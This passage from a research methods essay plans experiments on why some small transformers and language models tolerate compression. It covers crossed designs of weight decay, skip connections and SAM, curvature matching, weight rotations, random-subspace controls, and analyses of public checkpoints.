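The *main effect* of a factor is the average tolerance with it minus the average without it. For weight decay, the averages are 60% and 30%, so the main effect is 30 points, the same as the total effect in the earlier example. Skip connections add 20 points (55% against 35%), and SAM adds 10 (50% against 40%). Every main effect uses all 40 runs, 20 with the factor and 20 without, which makes a crossed design more efficient than a separate experiment for each factor.

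An *interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Weight decay raises tolerance from 35% to 75% with skip connections, a gain of 40 points, but from 25% to 45% without them, a gain of 20. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 20 points. Changing one setting at a time from a single starting point would not reveal it.

The size of an interaction depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. In the same example, weight decay multiplies tolerance by 2.1 with skip connections and by 1.8 without them, so most of the interaction disappears when measured as a ratio. Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If single runs vary by about 10 points around their group's average, the standard error is about 3 points for a main effect and 6 for this interaction. Five seeds would be enough to detect the invented effects but could easily miss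 smaller ones.

Measuring curvature may require more seeds than measuring tolerance. Harwani's weight-decay runs for modulus 97 had an average largest eigenvalue of 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.21 over three seeds. Comparing logarithms of curvature would stop one extreme run from dominating the average.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Factors that raise tolerance | Timing | After matching for curvature |
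|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Whichever ones lower curvature, including SAM | Tolerance changes when curvature changes | The effects mostly disappear |
| Architecture | Skip connections, with or without weight decay and SAM | Already visible at memorisation | The effect of skip connections remains |
| Regularisation, apart from geometry | Weight decay | Also visible in networks that never generalise | The effect of weight decay remains |

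Xu's more specific claim implies that tolerance rises when the network generalises. If tolerance rises by the same amount in matched networks that are still memorising after equally long training with the same weight decay, generalisation is not the cause.

More than one explanation can be right. If weight decay has a large total effect that disappears after matching for curvature, it works by flattening the loss, which supports both the regularisation and geometry explanations. If the effect remains and the relative error is smaller, weight decay probably works by changing the weights that compression alters. A large interaction between skip connections and weight decay would support the view that the architecture determines how much tolerance training can add.

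The explanation may also differ between perturbations. For example, weight decay could explain tolerance to truncation by lowering the rank of the weight matrices, while curvature explains tolerance to noise. Averaging the five tolerances into one score would hide such a difference.

### Networks that never generalise without weight decay

If small transformers seldom generalise without weight decay, as in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, about half of the 40 runs would memorise the training data without generalising. Weight decay would then coincide almost perfectly with generalisation, so a difference in tolerance could come from either.

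The experiment therefore needs networks in all four of these groups:

| | Still memorising | Generalised |
|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | Train on only 10–20% of the pairs | Train on 30% of the pairs |
| Without weight decay | Train on the same pairs as the group above or the group to the right | Train on more pairs, or use a method that groks without weight decay |

Nanda and colleagues' results show that the upper row is practical. With a weight decay of 1, networks that saw 10% or 20% of the pairs had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Comparing them with networks trained on the same pairs without weight decay would isolate the effect of weight decay during memorisation.

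The lower right group is harder to produce. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, but those runs also used weight decay. Without weight decay, softmax collapse may stop learning early, so extra data may not be enough to make the network generalise. If extra data did make it generalise immediately, there would be no memorisation stage.

Prieto and colleagues' slower-growing replacement for the exponential in the softmax is a better candidate. If every run in the main design uses it, weight decay can vary while all the networks generalise. But it changes the loss function, so curvature values would not be comparable with those of ordinary networks. It also needs a pilot on this architecture. A second set of 40 runs with the ordinary softmax would show whether weight decay affects tolerance in the same way.

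Dropout is less suitable as a substitute for weight decay. Some of Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked with dropout instead of weight decay, but these networks' weights had a less concentrated structure, perhaps because dropout requires redundancy. Using dropout would therefore replace one form of regularisation with another that may itself affect tolerance.

### Matching and adjusting

Loss, confidence, weight norm and weight spread can all differ between the eight combinations. The first analysis should not adjust for them, since a factor may work through any of them. If weight decay helps by reducing the spread of the weights, matching networks for spread would remove the effect under study. A second analysis should then adjust for them, to test the narrower question of what effect remains when a given quantity is equal.

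| Quantity | How to make networks comparable |
|---|---|
| Training loss and confidence | Divide each network's output scores by its own constant, chosen to give all networks the same training loss |
| Weight norm | Use perturbations relative to the size of the weights |
| Weight spread | Record the range of each row divided by its standard deviation, and change it by rotation |
| Size of the compression error | Record it for each matrix, and compare the damage at equal relative error |
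| Length of training | Compare copies from the same epoch |

Dividing the scores by a constant does not change the predicted classes, and it can give a network that fits every training pair any small loss. The experimenter then measures curvature and the rise in loss again. Tolerance as measured by accuracy does not change, so a difference that appears in the loss but not in accuracy is probably due to confidence.

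Adjusting for norm by regression would be less reliable. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports a trade-off between sharpness and norm in most of the architectures it tests, so flatter networks tended to have larger weights. When sharpness and norm are correlated like this, a regression on 40 networks can't estimate their separate effects precisely.

Even networks matched for weight spread can differ in how easy they are to round, because errors also build up from layer to layer, as Vlassis and colleagues found. The experimenter should therefore also record the relative error in the signal after each layer.

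### Changing the weights but not the function

Some changes to a trained network's weights don't affect what it computes. For example, multiplying an attention head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves every attention score the same, as does applying the same rotation to both sets of weights.

Rescaling checks the method. It changes the ordinary Hessian trace but should leave all five tolerances unchanged, because each perturbation scales with the weights. If a tolerance changes, the code probably contains an error. If the trace had predicted tolerance well across the 40 networks, rescaling would also show that the prediction depends on how training happened to scale the matrices.

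Rotation changes the spread of the weights but not the function or the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can estimate the effect of spread alone. If a network trained without weight decay is rotated to have the same spread as one trained with it, and the two are then equally easy to round, spread could explain why they differed before the rotation, without flatter geometry.

A further control separates the size of a compression error from its direction. The experimenter keeps the size of each weight's error but flips its sign at random, then measures the loss again. If rounding raises the loss by 0.02 and the randomised errors raise it by 0.05 on average, the rounding error points in a less harmful direction than is typical for an error of its size.

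### Random subspaces

The same approach can test Xu's argument that errors along the directions of training do little harm. The experimenter adds errors of equal length inside the execution manifold and inside random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, then compares the rise in loss. If Xu is right, errors inside the execution manifold should raise the loss less than errors inside the random subspaces, but only after the network generalises.

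The random subspaces must be drawn from the same weights as the execution manifold. Xu built the manifold from attention weights, about 131,000 of the network's 290,000 weights, but compared it with random subspaces of the whole network. If a vector lay entirely in the attention weights, a random subspace of those weights would contain about 1.5 times as much of its length as a random subspace of the whole network. Xu found 1.8 to 2.9 times the random share, and part of that excess could therefore reflect which matrices the vectors lie in.

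Damage from random errors also varies from one subspace to the next. Xu averaged over five random subspaces, which gives a rough estimate but is too few to show whether the execution manifold is unusual. With 100 random subspaces, the experimenter could count how many are at least as tolerant as the execution manifold.

### SAM as an imperfect way to change geometry

No method sets curvature directly during training, and SAM changes other things as well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies two-layer networks in which some of the flattest solutions do not generalise. In certain cases, sharpness-minimising methods still found solutions that generalise, so flatness alone could not explain their success. Flatness alone may also fail to explain why networks trained with these methods tolerate perturbation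 and compression.

A second flattening method would help test the geometric explanation. Na and colleagues used weight averaging alongside SAM, and the experimenter can average copies of the weights from the ordinary runs with little extra computation. The geometric explanation becomes more credible if tolerance follows curvature under both methods. If SAM and averaging lower curvature by the same amount but raise tolerance by very different amounts, something besides curvature matters.

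Cheng and colleagues distinguish a useful regulariser from a good explanation, because penalising a quantity can improve a network even if that quantity does not explain the differences between trained networks. SAM could therefore reliably produce tolerant networks even if sharpness poorly predicts which of the 40 networks are tolerant.

### Testing whether curvature accounts for the differences

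Cheng and colleagues use linear regression and a simpler ranking check to test how well two measures together explain generalisation. The check applies equally well to tolerance. It uses every pair of networks in which one has both lower curvature and a smaller compression error, and so should be the more tolerant of the two. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which that network is less tolerant. It is 0 if the two measures always predict the order correctly and about a half if they are useless. Forty networks form 780 pairs, but the check excludes those in which each network is lower on only one measure. It does not assume that tolerance is a linear function of curvature.

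Cheng and colleagues also found that sharpness often explained generalisation much better when they measured it with larger perturbations. Using sharpness measured this way to explain tolerance risks circular reasoning. The average rise in loss under relative noise already measures tolerance to that noise, so it cannot explain that tolerance. An experiment can still use it to test whether tolerance to noise predicts tolerance to rounding or pruning.

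Pooling the networks can mislead too. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. They connect this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. If weight decay makes networks both sharper and more tolerant for separate reasons, sharper networks can look more tolerant in the pooled data even if flatter ones are more tolerant at each weight-decay setting. The analysis should therefore also compare networks within each combination of settings.

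### What published studies have done

No published study appears to have crossed architecture, weight decay and SAM and then compressed the networks, or to have estimated how much of an effect on compression passes through flatness. Existing work covers parts of the design:

| Study | What it varied or compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harwani | Weight decay and SAM, crossed, with five seeds | Compression |
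| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Weight decay, SAM and augmentation, with matched seeds | Compression in the main experiments |
| Na and colleagues | SAM and ordinary training, followed by compression | The crossing with architecture and weight decay |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sharpness and complexity together, across many networks | Tolerance as the outcome |
| *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* | One training setting at a time, followed by rounding | Interactions and a mediation analysis |

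Cost is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, at least for small networks. Grokking researchers usually want to explain generalisation, while compression researchers usually work with language models, for which 40 full training runs would be expensive.

### Language models and public checkpoints

Results on modular addition may not carry over to language models, which learn from far more varied data and seldom memorise most of it before they generalise. Public checkpoints allow some of the same measurements at a realistic scale. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* reports how much damage rounding does to a set of these checkpoints, and researchers could apply noise, pruning and truncation to the same set.

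The scale of measurement matters more here because the checkpoints differ in their loss before rounding. The study divides the rise in loss by the loss before rounding, so a rise of 0.1 counts as 3.3% for a model with a loss of 3 and as 5% for one with a loss of 2. For accuracy, it divides the fall by the share of wrong answers before rounding, so a fall from 60% to 56% counts as 10%, while a fall from 90% to 86% counts as 40%. The choice of scale can change how the checkpoints rank, so a careful comparison would also report absolute changes.

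Such comparisons are observational, because developers chose the settings for their own reasons and often changed several at once. After SmolLM3's main training, for example, extending the length of text it could handle reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding. A later stage that added general reasoning greatly increased the damage, and the next two stages, training on examples and on preferences between answers, reduced it again. Each stage brought new data, and some also changed the training objective, so it is unclear which change mattered. Successive copies from one run also share most of their history, so a hundred of them provide far less evidence than a hundred independent runs.

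Public models also barely vary in the architectural factor, since nearly all large language models have skip connections. Removing these connections from a trained model would damage it without showing how a model trained without them would behave.

Researchers can still experiment on a public model after training by rotating or rescaling its weights, randomising the direction of the rounding error, or averaging several copies. For example, the released version of SmolLM3 combines 90% of the weights from the preference-training stage with 10% from an earlier checkpoint, and rounding degraded it less than either component. Researchers can compare the average directly with its two components, but they would still have to measure curvature and error size to learn why it did better.

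Researchers could also start several training runs from one public checkpoint and change only chosen settings, as Watts and colleagues did with SAM. Crossing SAM with weight decay this way would take four short runs per seed and test their effects and interaction at a scale where retraining from the beginning is impractical. These runs could not show what the same settings would have done earlier in training, when most of the structure of the weights formed.
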